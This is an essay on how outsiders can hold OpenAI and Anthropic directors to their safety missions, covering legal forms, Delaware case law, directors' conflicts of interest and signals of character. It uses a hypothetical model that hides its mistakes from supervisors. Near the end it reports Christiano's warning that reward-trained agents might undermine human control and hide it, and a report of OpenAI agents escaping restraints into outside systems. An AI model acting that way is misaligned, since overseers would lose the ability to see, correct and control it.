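# How outsiders can hold AI lab directors to a safety or public-benefit mission

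## What AI lab directors owe, and to whom they answer

A board of directors holds final legal authority over a company or a nonprofit. It chooses the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approves the biggest decisions, but leaves the daily work to managers. At most companies, the board's job is to make money for the owners. A few companies that build advanced AI have also promised to pursue a public purpose, or mission. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each written theirs into their founding documents, and their directors must give it weight even when that costs money.

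OpenAI's mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", according to *Our structure* on its website. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means, roughly, AI that does most paid work better than people do. Anthropic's mission is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". That wording comes from its certificate of incorporation, the founding document a company files with the state, as quoted in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, June 2026) has almost the same wording.

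Both companies have changed the missions in their certificates before. OpenAI's first certificate gave its purpose as funding AI research and sharing the technology openly where possible. Anthropic's 2021 certificate, which Willison (2026) found, gave the goal as "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Anyone who wants to hold a director to the mission therefore needs the certificate that was in force at the time. But a director cannot work out from either company's mission statement whether to hold back a particular model. That decision depends more on which reasons the law lets a director consider, and these vary with the organisation's legal form.

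### Why shareholder control does not protect a mission

In an ordinary company, directors answer to the shareholders, who elect them and can replace them. Directors also owe fiduciary duties of loyalty (acting for the company and not for private advantage) and care (finding out what matters before deciding), and a shareholder who thinks a director has broken either duty can sue.

Both of these powers belong to people who mostly bought their shares to make money. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explained how a company can abandon ethical practices even when many of its shareholders care about them. Suppose a firm accepts lower profits to keep its factories clean, and a bidder who plans to run them dirty offers a high price for the shares. Each small shareholder knows that their shares won't decide whether the bid succeeds, feels no responsibility for the outcome, and sells. Directors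 who want to keep their seats can see this coming, so they drop the clean practices before any bidder appears. Many directors also believe the law requires them to maximise profit, which pushes them the same way even without the threat of a takeover.

Hart and Zingales called this amoral drift. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic and adds a second source of pressure. These companies cannot do without their staff and big technology partners, who hold large stakes in future profits. When OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, employees who threatened to leave for Microsoft brought him back, with Microsoft's help and without a shareholder vote. The chapter's argument is a prediction, and Anthropic has had no comparable crisis to test it. Still, it points to a gap, because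 shielding directors from shareholders removes one pressure towards profit but puts no one in place to push for the mission.

One hypothetical decision shows how the legal forms differ. Suppose a lab has finished a model that its sales staff expect to earn a billion dollars a quarter, but its testers have found that the model sometimes conceals its own mistakes from the people supervising it. The testers do not know why, and they want three more months to find out. The board has to decide whether to wait or release the model now.

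### The ordinary corporation

Meta and Alphabet, Google's owner, are ordinary for-profit corporations. Delaware law governs a large share of big American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and the state's Court of Chancery hears the disputes. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, one of the court's judges, Cook (2026), restated that directors of an ordinary corporation must try to maximise its long-term value for its stockholders (shareholders). They may also look after customers, staff or the public, but only as a means to that end. Quoting Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, Cook wrote that the stockholders' interest "must always, within legal limits, be the end".

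Cook also relied on *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a 2024 case against Meta's directors. The plaintiff, who owned shares in many other companies, argued that the directors should consider the harm Meta's conduct did to diversified shareholders' other investments. This would have tied the public interest to shareholders' financial interests, but the argument failed because directors serve stockholders as owners of that one firm.

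So Alphabet's directors may hold back the model with the concealment problem if they think lawsuits, angry regulators or lost customers would cost more than the delay. Such costs can be very large. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the subject at annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. But the directors may not delay the model purely for humanity's sake while accepting that stockholders will end up poorer.

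Hardly any director would put it that way in the minutes, and a court would rarely investigate. Delaware judges separate the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is how closely a court examines whether they did it. For most decisions, courts apply the business judgment rule, under which a judge does not second-guess a choice that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. Courts look more closely when directors sell control of the company, and most closely when directors have a personal interest in a deal. The business judgment rule protects a board whether it waits or releases the model with the fault unexplained. Unless some other law forbids the release, no outsider can use the directors' duties to stop it.

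Voting them out is no easier. Google's founders hold shares with extra votes, which SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes as keeping founders in charge even with a smaller financial stake. Mark Zuckerberg has the same kind of control at Meta. In practice, directors at both companies answer to founders, who may or may not care about safety.

### The nonprofit

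A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the charity's purpose, and *Amoral Drift* explains that usually only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue them for breaching those duties. The attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and supervises charities on behalf of the public.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and still has one at the top, the OpenAI Foundation. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation has appointed the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that builds and sells the models. California and Delaware allowed the restructuring on conditions. Under paragraph 5 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's directors owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries, and must "act in support and furtherance of the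 Mission". The Foundation's certificate rules out working for "the private gain of any person", as quoted in *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that includes a former OpenAI employee.

If a nonprofit board were deciding whether to release the model, a director who voted for release because investors wanted their money would breach the duty to the mission. But a director could vote the same way without breaching it by arguing that the model will help sick people now, that the revenue pays for safety research, or that a less careful competitor will fill the gap. Some of those arguments might be right. The duty limits the reasons a director may act on, but a one-sentence mission still allows many.

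### The public benefit corporation

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. A PBC is a for-profit company with ordinary investors, but its certificate of incorporation must name at least one specific public benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both PBCs. Section 365(a), in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, requires directors to run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, "the best interests of those materially affected by the corporation's conduct", and the public benefits named in the certificate.

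The section gives no weights or order of priority. Under subsection (b), a PBC's directors have no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Anthropic's mission is meant to benefit humanity, but this rule means nobody can sue on the ground that the directors owed them its fulfilment. The law treats directors as having done their duty to the stockholders and the company if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not make a decision so bad that nobody of "ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it.

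Subsection (c) softens the duty further. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would at an ordinary company. Without a conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when a court decides whether the company's charter spares the director from paying damages. A PBC can adopt a stricter rule on that last point in its charter.

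Courts had said very little about this until Cook's ruling in July 2026. The case involved MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. Early in 2025 it ran short of cash, and two of its lenders offered a rescue that would raise their combined holding from about 25% of the stock to about 85%. Investors with more than half the stock wrote to object and asked for a vote. The company's lawyer and chief executive had also recommended a vote. A committee of three directors approved the deal without one, and investors who held nearly 30% of the stock sued.

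The investors lost at the first stage. When directors of an ordinary corporation sell control, Delaware law expects them to get the best price they reasonably can. Cook held that PBC directors cannot have this duty, because it contradicts the requirement that they balance interests. The protection in section 365(b) then defeated the claims. The investors had conceded that the three directors were disinterested and that there was no showing of gross carelessness to be made against them. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) explains that to show the "ordinary, sound judgment" condition was not met, a plaintiff would in effect have to show that the company got nothing for what it gave.

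Gibson Dunn, a law firm that advises companies, warns clients not to read too much into the decision, because a higher court may see it differently and investors who concede less may do better. Cook also left open whether courts should check that a PBC board's balancing was reasonable when it sells control. Outsiders can use one hint in the opinion, that PBC directors have to inform themselves about all three interests, including the public benefit. Gibson Dunn accordingly advises boards to record how they considered each one, and those records are what a later challenger would want to read.

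Unlike Alphabet's directors, a PBC's directors can hold back the model with the concealment problem and say openly that they are doing so for the public at the stockholders' expense. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos because it considered the model too risky for public release. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, noted how unusual this was for a company worth around $380 billion that was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's later prospectus warns buyers that the mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports. An investor who has read that warning has weak grounds to complain about a delay.

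But section 365 allowed Anthropic to withhold the model and did not require it to. A PBC board that reads the testers' report, discusses it and releases the model anyway has very probably satisfied the law. Only a board that refused to consider the danger at all would clearly be in breach, and someone would still have to prove that it had refused.

Anthropic acknowledges this weakness in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which says the PBC form lets directors balance the public interest against shareholder returns but "does not make the directors of the corporation directly accountable to other stakeholders". Its remedy was to let a majority of the board be elected by a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The seven co-founders together will cast 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Investors who buy the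 publicly offered shares cannot outvote the trust or the co-founders.

### OpenAI's mission-only rule

OpenAI Group's directors have the same balancing duty for most of its business, but the two attorneys general wanted a stricter rule on safety. Paragraph 8 of the California memorandum describes a provision in the company's certificate under which the board must "consider only the Mission" on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise" and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, lists a matching condition from Delaware's attorney general. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release, must follow the same rule.

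Here OpenAI Group's directors may not consider the billion dollars a quarter as something owed to investors. A director who votes to release the faulty model because the company cannot afford to miss its sales target has broken the rule, even if the model turns out to be harmless. An Anthropic director could lawfully give the same reason, as one consideration among several. On paper, OpenAI's directors are under the stricter duty in this one area. But they face the same difficulty as the nonprofit, because Paragraph 8 does not settle whether they may still consider revenue as a means to the mission, on the argument that a lab without money cannot make AGI go well for anybody.

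It is also unclear which decisions the rule covers. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the rule the most important gain from the negotiations, but regretted that it does not explicitly cover other decisions where profit and mission can conflict, such as lobbying. Nearly a year later, Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had still not published how it interprets "safety and security". The term surely covers a decision to release a model, but an outsider cannot tell whether it covers a decision to cut the testing budget or speed up training.

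The present rule is also weaker than OpenAI's earlier one. Before the restructuring, the operating agreement of OpenAI's commercial arm put the mission above everything else in every kind of decision. OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in December 2024, would have dropped that priority altogether, but the present rule keeps part of it.

Safety decisions at OpenAI Group are not supposed to involve balancing, which may have a legal advantage that nobody seems to have tested. Section 365(b) protects directors when they make decisions that involve the balancing requirement, so a director who weighed profit in a safety decision might be unable to claim that protection. But a court could decide otherwise, since the company remains a PBC and its directors remain PBC directors.

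In September 2026 every director of the Foundation except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. These directors owe everything to the mission when they act for the Foundation, but must balance it against investors' financial interests when they act for OpenAI Group, except on safety matters. The California memorandum requires annual training to help them keep the two roles apart. Because the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and can also remove them, the directors who sit on both boards mostly answer to themselves. Other shareholders can remove some of OpenAI Group's directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

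### What outside pressure needs

A legal duty does nothing on its own. Pressure from outside changes what a director does only if four conditions hold at once:

- **A standard.** The director has promised or owes something definite enough that people can recognise a breach.
- **A way to see conduct.** Somebody outside the boardroom can find out what the director did, and preferably why.
- **Someone with power to act.** A voter, regulator, court or other body is able to respond, and willing to.
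- **A consequence the director cares about.** This might be the loss of the seat, of money or of a good name, and it varies from one person to another.

Section 365 gave the MPower investors a standard to hold the directors to, and owning nearly 30% of the stock gave them the power to sue, but they did not know what the committee had discussed. Stockholders in Delaware can demand a company's books and records before suing, and Cook remarked twice that these investors had not done so. Late in the case, they argued that the directors had never balanced anything, but they had no facts to support this. The possible consequences for the directors were also weak, because under MPower's charter they would owe damages only if they had acted in bad faith.

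A member of the public who believes that Anthropic released a model too early is in an even worse position. They can quote the mission, but under section 365(b) the directors owed them no duty to follow it. A PBC must report on its public benefit to its stockholders at least every two years, but Delaware law doesn't require it to show the report to anyone else. At OpenAI the safety standard is more specific and two attorneys general can act on it, but the public doesn't know which decisions OpenAI counts as safety decisions, so it often can't tell whether the standard applied.

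## Finding out what directors stand to gain

Outsiders who want to put pressure on a director, or predict how that director will vote, should first find out what the director stands to gain or lose from the board's decisions. A director whose fortune depends on the next model release, for example, will hardly care about losing a board seat or a fee. Outsiders have to piece this information together from documents that companies, charities and courts produce for other purposes.

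| Interest | Where to look | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | A charity's tax form; a listed company's prospectus and yearly statement to shareholders | Anything since the last filing, which may be a year old |
| Shares in the lab | The prospectus | Holdings in a company that is still private |
| Stakes in suppliers and customers | Court exhibits; the "related party" pages of a prospectus | Most private investments, and their size |
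| Seats on two boards | The organisations' own announcements | Which role a director had in mind when voting |
| Future jobs | Career histories | Offers and hopes |
| Reputation | Speeches, past resignations | Whose good opinion the director wants |

The last two rows are mostly guesswork, but they matter. Of the four OpenAI directors who voted to fire Altman in 2023, three lost their seats within weeks, and a director who hopes for seats on other boards will have noticed the risk of voting to fire a CEO.

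### What a charity's tax form shows

Most American charities file Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service each year, and anyone can read it. It lists what each director received from the charity and from related organisations, so it is the first place to look for the pay of the OpenAI Foundation's directors.

The form comes out long after the year it covers. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* (2026) reports that OpenAI's form for 2024 came out in November 2025. The figures for the end of 2025 reached the press only in December 2026, when The New York Times obtained a new filing, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

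It is also narrow. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), cautioned that these forms are a poor guide to how far OpenAI's activities serve its charitable mission. They are also a poor guide to conflicts of interest. A charity must state whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy but need not publish it. The form omits directors' private investments unless the charity itself dealt with the firms they invested in, and at OpenAI the for-profit company usually signs the contracts.

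Pay figures can leave out some of what a director stands to gain, and Altman is the clearest example. He has an annual salary of $65,000 and no direct shares in OpenAI, according to Exame's *Musk x Altman* (2026). Those two facts alone would make him look like one of the least conflicted chief executives in the industry.

### Altman's outside investments

More about Altman's financial interests came out in court in May 2026. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, had sued the company and Altman for allegedly betraying its charitable purpose. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of Altman's stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, with their market value at the end of 2025. The stakes totalled more than $2 billion, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms*. The largest were $1.7 billion in Helion Energy,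 which is trying to build a fusion power plant, $633 million in the software company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, an anti-ageing drug company.

Helion is the most worrying of these. It has no revenue, so a customer as big as OpenAI could raise its valuation a lot. Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion, and vouched for the deal. He also testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" when the two companies signed an agreement in 2024, which he did not sign. Both statements can be true, but he stepped out of the decision because of his conflict of interest only after he had put the idea to the board and recommended it. He stayed on Helion's own board until March 2026, when the companies were exploring a larger deal.

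There was a similar dispute over Reddit, the discussion site, in which Altman's stake was worth over $600 million on the day it went public in 2024. Molo said this gave Altman an "obvious conflict" in leading talks on a content deal between Reddit and OpenAI that May. Altman replied that the board was to approve the final terms and that "I had other people in the room with me". He called this a standard recusal, though a recused person is not normally in the room at all. According to Exame, he also testified that other executives led the talks.

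Critics also point to Cerebras, a chipmaker with a contract to supply OpenAI with computing power. The Indian Express puts the contract at $10 billion, while *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment of OpenAI's first year under the restructuring agreements, puts it at $20 billion. Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million, under 0.2% of the holdings on the list. He should have declared this conflict, but it is unlikely to have swayed a billionaire. The *Report Card* also names OpenAI director Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI president Greg Brockman as Cerebras shareholders but doesn't give the size of their stakes, so outsiders can't judge how much they stood to gain from the contract.

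The exhibit was soon out of date. By June 2026, a new investment in Helion had raised the value of Altman's stake to at least $4.1 billion, and his Cerebras shares had risen more than sixfold, according to Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese retelling of reports in The Wall Street Journal and The Information. At six times its old value, the Cerebras stake would be worth only about $20 million.

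Without the lawsuit, the public might not have seen the list for years, because OpenAI is still private and does not have to publish such information. It has submitted a confidential draft prospectus, and the public version will have to describe its larger dealings with directors and their firms.

### Customers and partners on the board

Other directors besides Altman have outside interests. Not For Private Gain (2026) found that six of the Foundation's ten directors in September 2026 had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which both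 buy from OpenAI.

These ties create different incentives. A bank's chief executive wants good models soon, but would also suffer if a model hid its mistakes from the bank's staff. BNY could change suppliers and survive, but Sierra and Poe depend on OpenAI's models for the product itself, so Taylor and D'Angelo have more to lose from a delay or a price rise. OpenAI's managers can also offer any customer early access or better terms, so a customer's chief executive who sits on the board may not want to fall out with them.

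The overlap between OpenAI's two boards has shrunk only slightly. Paragraph 14 of the California memorandum required at least one director besides the safety committee's chair to sit only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation met the requirement in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

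One advantage of overlap between the two boards is that the Foundation's directors know what the company is doing without having to ask. But Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that if these directors end up loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss them is "effectively meaningless". Outsiders can see the overlap on OpenAI's website, but not how the directors handle it. The group has asked OpenAI to report cases where directors' duties to the Foundation and the company clashed, what the directors decided, and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer.

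### When a board judges its own independence

Paragraph 15 of the memorandum requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, and must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". The weak point is that the directors themselves decide which of them qualify, because the same sentence includes the phrase "in the determination of the PBC Board".

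OpenAI Group has nine directors, including all six people on Not For Private Gain's list. If the board counts only Altman, its one employee, as not independent, eight of the nine are independent and the board easily meets the requirement. If it counts all six as not independent, only three are independent and the board is in breach. The directors therefore have a strong reason to read "could compromise" narrowly, and most of them would be ruling on their own or a colleague's ties. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, and there is no public confirmation of who sits on the three committees that paragraph 16 reserves for independent directors.

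A fixed test would be of limited help. Under Nasdaq's rules, a director who is also an executive of one of the company's customers fails the test if that customer's payments exceed 5% of the company's yearly revenue or $200,000, whichever is more. OpenAI's revenue is large enough that a bank could buy a great deal from it and stay under 5%, so Vélez and Vince would probably pass.

Anthropic, now listed on Nasdaq, counts as a "controlled company" because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its board. This exempts it from some of the exchange's independence rules, including the requirement for an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee.

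### The Foundation's warrant

The OpenAI Foundation also has a financial interest of its own. Besides its shares in OpenAI Group, it holds a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the value of OpenAI Group's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has called this reward "significant additional equity" but has not disclosed the number of shares.

If the share price grows at a steady yearly rate g, it reaches the target when (1 + g)^15 = 10, so g = 10^(1/15) − 1, or about 16.6% a year. The Foundation's 26% of OpenAI was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, which values the whole company at $500 billion. In March 2026 investors put in $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, or $730 billion without their money. If they bought only new shares, and if the warrant counts from the restructuring price, the share price had already risen by 46% and needed to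 grow by about 14% a year from then on to reach the target.

Not For Private Gain objected that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed where caution might serve the public better, and could bias the Safety and Security Committee's decisions about releases. How much this matters depends on the share price and the time left. Holding a model back for three months would probably make no difference to the warrant if the shares were at three times their starting price with twelve years left, but it could cost the Foundation the whole reward if they were at nine and a half times with two months left.

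The directors themselves would receive none of this money, and the Foundation already gains from growth through its ordinary shares. Still, a director who wants to pay for medical research may find the warrant harder to ignore than a personal bonus, because wanting money for research does not feel greedy.

According to 凤凰网, the new tax filing values the Foundation's shares, warrant and other assets at a total of about $167 billion as of the end of 2025. If the shares were still worth at least $130 billion, the warrant was worth at most about $37 billion.

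### A fee against a shareholding

An invented example shows how to weigh a personal interest. Suppose a lab pays a director $200,000 a year, and the director also owns $50 million of shares in the company that supplies its chips. The board is deciding whether to delay a model's release by three months. The delay would postpone a large chip order and lower the supplier's share price by 4%.

The director earns the same fee whichever way they vote, but their shares lose $2 million in value if the board waits, which equals ten years of fees. If the stake were worth $100,000, the loss would be $4,000, about a week's fees, which is hardly worth worrying about.

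The share price might recover once the model came out. A disastrous release could also lower it by far more than 4%, so shareholders have some reason to be careful. But they have a financial reason to prevent harm to strangers only if that harm also hurts the company, through lawsuits or lost customers.

### What Anthropic's prospectus shows

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), directors who are not employees will get $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in shares, starting with the 2027 annual meeting. Committee chairs get another $30,000. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust get $400,000 each, all in cash. They may not own Anthropic shares, and their pay may not depend on the company's profits or actions.

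A companion article by Financial Express lists six directors' holdings. The table values them at the offering price of $83 a share, and the last column applies the 4% fall from the invented example.

| Director | Shares after the offering | Value | Loss from a 4% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | 237,259,602 | $19.7 billion | $788 million |
| Daniela Amodei, president | 238,030,562 | $19.8 billion | $790 million |
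| Vas Narasimhan | 176,050 | $14.6 million | $584,000 |
| Reed Hastings | 9,410 | $781,000 | $31,000 |
| Christopher Liddell | 9,410 | $781,000 | $31,000 |
| Yasmin Razavi | None in her own name | – | – |

The Amodeis have much less at stake financially in their pay than in their equity. Dario Amodei's total pay for 2025 was $17.96 million, Financial Express reports, and a 4% fall in the value of his equity would cost him more than forty times that. Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times, but even on the fifth he would keep, the loss would be nearly nine times his 2025 pay.

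Directors with small or blank entries may have other financial ties to the company's shares. Razavi is a general partner at Spark Capital, whose funds own Anthropic shares. She disclaims ownership of those shares, but partners in such firms usually take part of the profits, so readers can learn little about her incentives from the blank row. A charitable fund that Hastings set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering. He could not take that money back for himself, but the maximum is almost 400 times his personal holding. Liddell and his wife expressed interest in buying up to $3 million.

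Anthropic also meant the trust to improve directors' incentives, but the directors it elects still hold shares.

Outsiders can now keep this list up to date. Directors of a listed American company must generally report trades in its shares within two business days, on the public Form 4. The yearly statement to shareholders covers directors' pay and the company's larger dealings with their firms. It would show, for example, whether Anthropic had a reportable deal with Novartis, the drug company that Narasimhan runs.

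### Remedies, and who would still serve

The simplest remedy is to give directors no shares. This need not cost more, because a trustee's $400,000 in cash is close to an outside director's $425,000 in cash and shares. But Altman held no direct shares in OpenAI and still had stakes worth more than $2 billion in its business partners, so the rule would also have to cover shares in suppliers, customers and competitors. At Anthropic, that would include shares in Amazon and Alphabet, which own close to 11% and 10% of the company, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026).

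Divestment, which means selling the conflicting stake, works well for listed shares. A stake in a private company such as Helion is harder to sell, and the sale may bring a large tax bill. Divestment would not resolve the conflicts of Vélez and Vince, which come from their jobs.

Recusal works for a single contract if the director steps out before the first conversation, not just before the signature. It works poorly for a model release, which affects every supplier and customer at once. If all six OpenAI Group directors with ties stepped out, three would be left to decide.

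A public register of interests would list each director's outside stakes and jobs, with rough values, and record each recusal. The British parliament already keeps one for its members. A register would not remove conflicts of interest, but the public would have learned about Helion from one, instead of from a lawsuit years later.

The usual objection to all of these measures is that they shrink the pool of capable directors. People who understand the AI business have mostly worked or invested in it, and successful executives will not give up their jobs or savings for a part-time seat. This is a fair objection to forced sales and broad bans on shareholding, but a weak one to a register, since directors would only have to disclose their interests.

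The pool is also larger than the reply suggests. Anthropic found trustees who accept cash and no shares. Not For Private Gain lists no commercial ties for three of OpenAI Group's nine directors, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Paragraph 15 calls only for a majority, so even on the strictest reading OpenAI Group would need to replace only two of the other six directors with people who have no such ties.

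## Judging a director's character from outside

A director's financial stake doesn't determine whether they will vote against what the chief executive wants, so outsiders also need to judge character. Character here means how a person acts when they stand to lose something by keeping to the mission: whether they tell awkward truths, oppose their colleagues, and would give up the seat rather than take part in a breach. This is narrower than the usual meaning, because someone can be kind, generous and hard-working and still give way at a crucial meeting.

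Boards meet in private, and most of their votes require no one to give anything up, so outsiders have to infer a director's character from what the director has said and done elsewhere.

### Cheap and costly signals

Nearly every new director says that the mission matters, but someone who did not care about it would say the same. Scholars of international relations face this problem with governments that may be bluffing, and *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* gives the best-known solution, which is for a sincere person to do something that an insincere one would probably consider too great a sacrifice.

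A public statement about the importance of safety is weak evidence that a candidate for a board seat is committed to the mission, because uncommitted candidates can easily make one too. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 candidates are committed, and that 90% of the committed candidates and 70% of the others publish such a statement. That makes 450 statements from committed candidates and 350 from the rest. For an outsider who knows nothing else, a statement therefore raises the probability that a candidate is committed from 50% to 450/800, or about 56%.

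Suppose that 150 of 500 candidates who are committed to the mission (30%), but only 15 of 500 who are not (3%), have resigned from a well-paid job over a safety dispute. The probability that a candidate who resigned is committed is then 150/165, or 91%. The resignation is strong evidence because committed people are ten times as likely to resign, even though most of them never do.

Outsiders can also learn from what a candidate has not done, but here a missing routine statement matters more than the lack of a resignation over safety. A candidate who never resigned over safety still has a 42% chance of being committed, since most people never face that choice. If a candidate won't publish even a routine statement, the chance drops to 25%. So outsiders should give little credit for such a statement but worry if it is missing.

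People can also act principled for show. If a dramatic resignation became a good way to win a board seat, ambitious people would stage one. If 15% of the uncommitted candidates did so, instead of 3%, the 91% would fall to 67%. The best evidence is therefore a sacrifice the person made before anyone could have expected a reward for it.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if they back down. It describes four kinds, which the table applies to directors.

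| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | What a director could do |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if they break a public promise | Publish the events that would make them resign |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens next | Give up a job or sell a conflicting stake before joining |
| Installment costs | In stages, after making the promise | Publish an account of their votes every year |
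| Reducible costs | At the start, though they may recover some of it | Hire their own technical adviser, whose work later saves them time |

Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board in October 2023 when CSET published "Decoding Intentions", a paper she co-wrote. The paper criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot, and Altman objected. Outsiders could treat the criticism as evidence of her character because publishing it put her standing at OpenAI at risk. A month later, she voted to fire Altman.

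### Earlier posts and public positions

A director's conduct in earlier positions is usually the best evidence of character, because the director was not yet trying to win this board seat. Outsiders should look for votes cast in the minority, refusals and resignations. Public offices leave much better records of these than company boards do.

Ben Bernanke, whom Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed as a trustee in July 2026, chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. The Fed names the members who vote against its interest-rate decisions and releases full transcripts of the meetings about five years later, so anyone can read how Bernanke treated people who disagreed with him during the 2008 financial crisis. Reed Hastings, one of Anthropic's directors, has served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft, but the public has no comparable record of his years there.

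Hastings also gave $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). The gift was a real expense, but it is better evidence of his interest in the subject than of his willingness to oppose Anthropic's managers, because a rich person could make such a gift without being willing to oppose them.

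A resignation on principle is stronger evidence of character. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) mentions Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 to draw attention to what he considers irresponsible AI development. Whether or not he was right about Anthropic, few people would give up their job to make that point unless they believed it.

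Relying on public records favours famous people over experts. After Bernanke, the trust next appointed Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Both men made their names outside AI safety. Bernanke's record can show that he acts with courage in a crisis, but not whether he could tell a serious test result from a trivial one. A brave director who can't tell the difference may never notice when courage is needed. I would still test for character, but a board also needs some people who can understand the testers' report without a manager explaining it. Their records are harder to find, so an outsider may have to talk to their former colleagues.

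### Christiano's statement

Most statements made when a director joins a board are interchangeable and easy to make, so outsiders learn almost nothing from them, though they may be sincere. Hastings said that he believed in Anthropic's approach. Vas Narasimhan wrote that Anthropic was showing that AI "can be both transformative and responsible", according to R&D World's *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026). Bernanke promised to contribute "in any way I can to this critical mission" in Anthropic's announcement (2026). When Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined OpenAI's board, OpenAI (2024) wrote that his appointment reflected its commitment to safety and security.

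Paul Christiano was more forthcoming when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on September 9, 2026. From 2017 to 2021, he had led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend. He then founded a nonprofit research group and later worked for the US government on testing AI models. The Foundation gave him a seat on its Safety and Security Committee and made him a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board. He kept his post as a government adviser but will recuse himself there from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

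Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that there was a meaningful risk of people permanently losing control of AI "in the very near term". His subjective estimates were 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He argued that AI could soon take over AI research and speed it up enormously, while developers still train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. Such training might lead the agents to undermine human control and hide having done so. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He was joining the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion".

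Directors rarely write that about their own organisation in their first week, and critics can quote it for as long as Christiano serves. It is good evidence that he is candid about the danger. But he had worked on these risks for years, so he risked less by writing it than a banker would have. OpenAI also had reasons to welcome a director well known for worrying about AI. Ammon News reported that OpenAI's AI agents had recently broken out of their restraints and got into outside computer systems without its researchers knowing.

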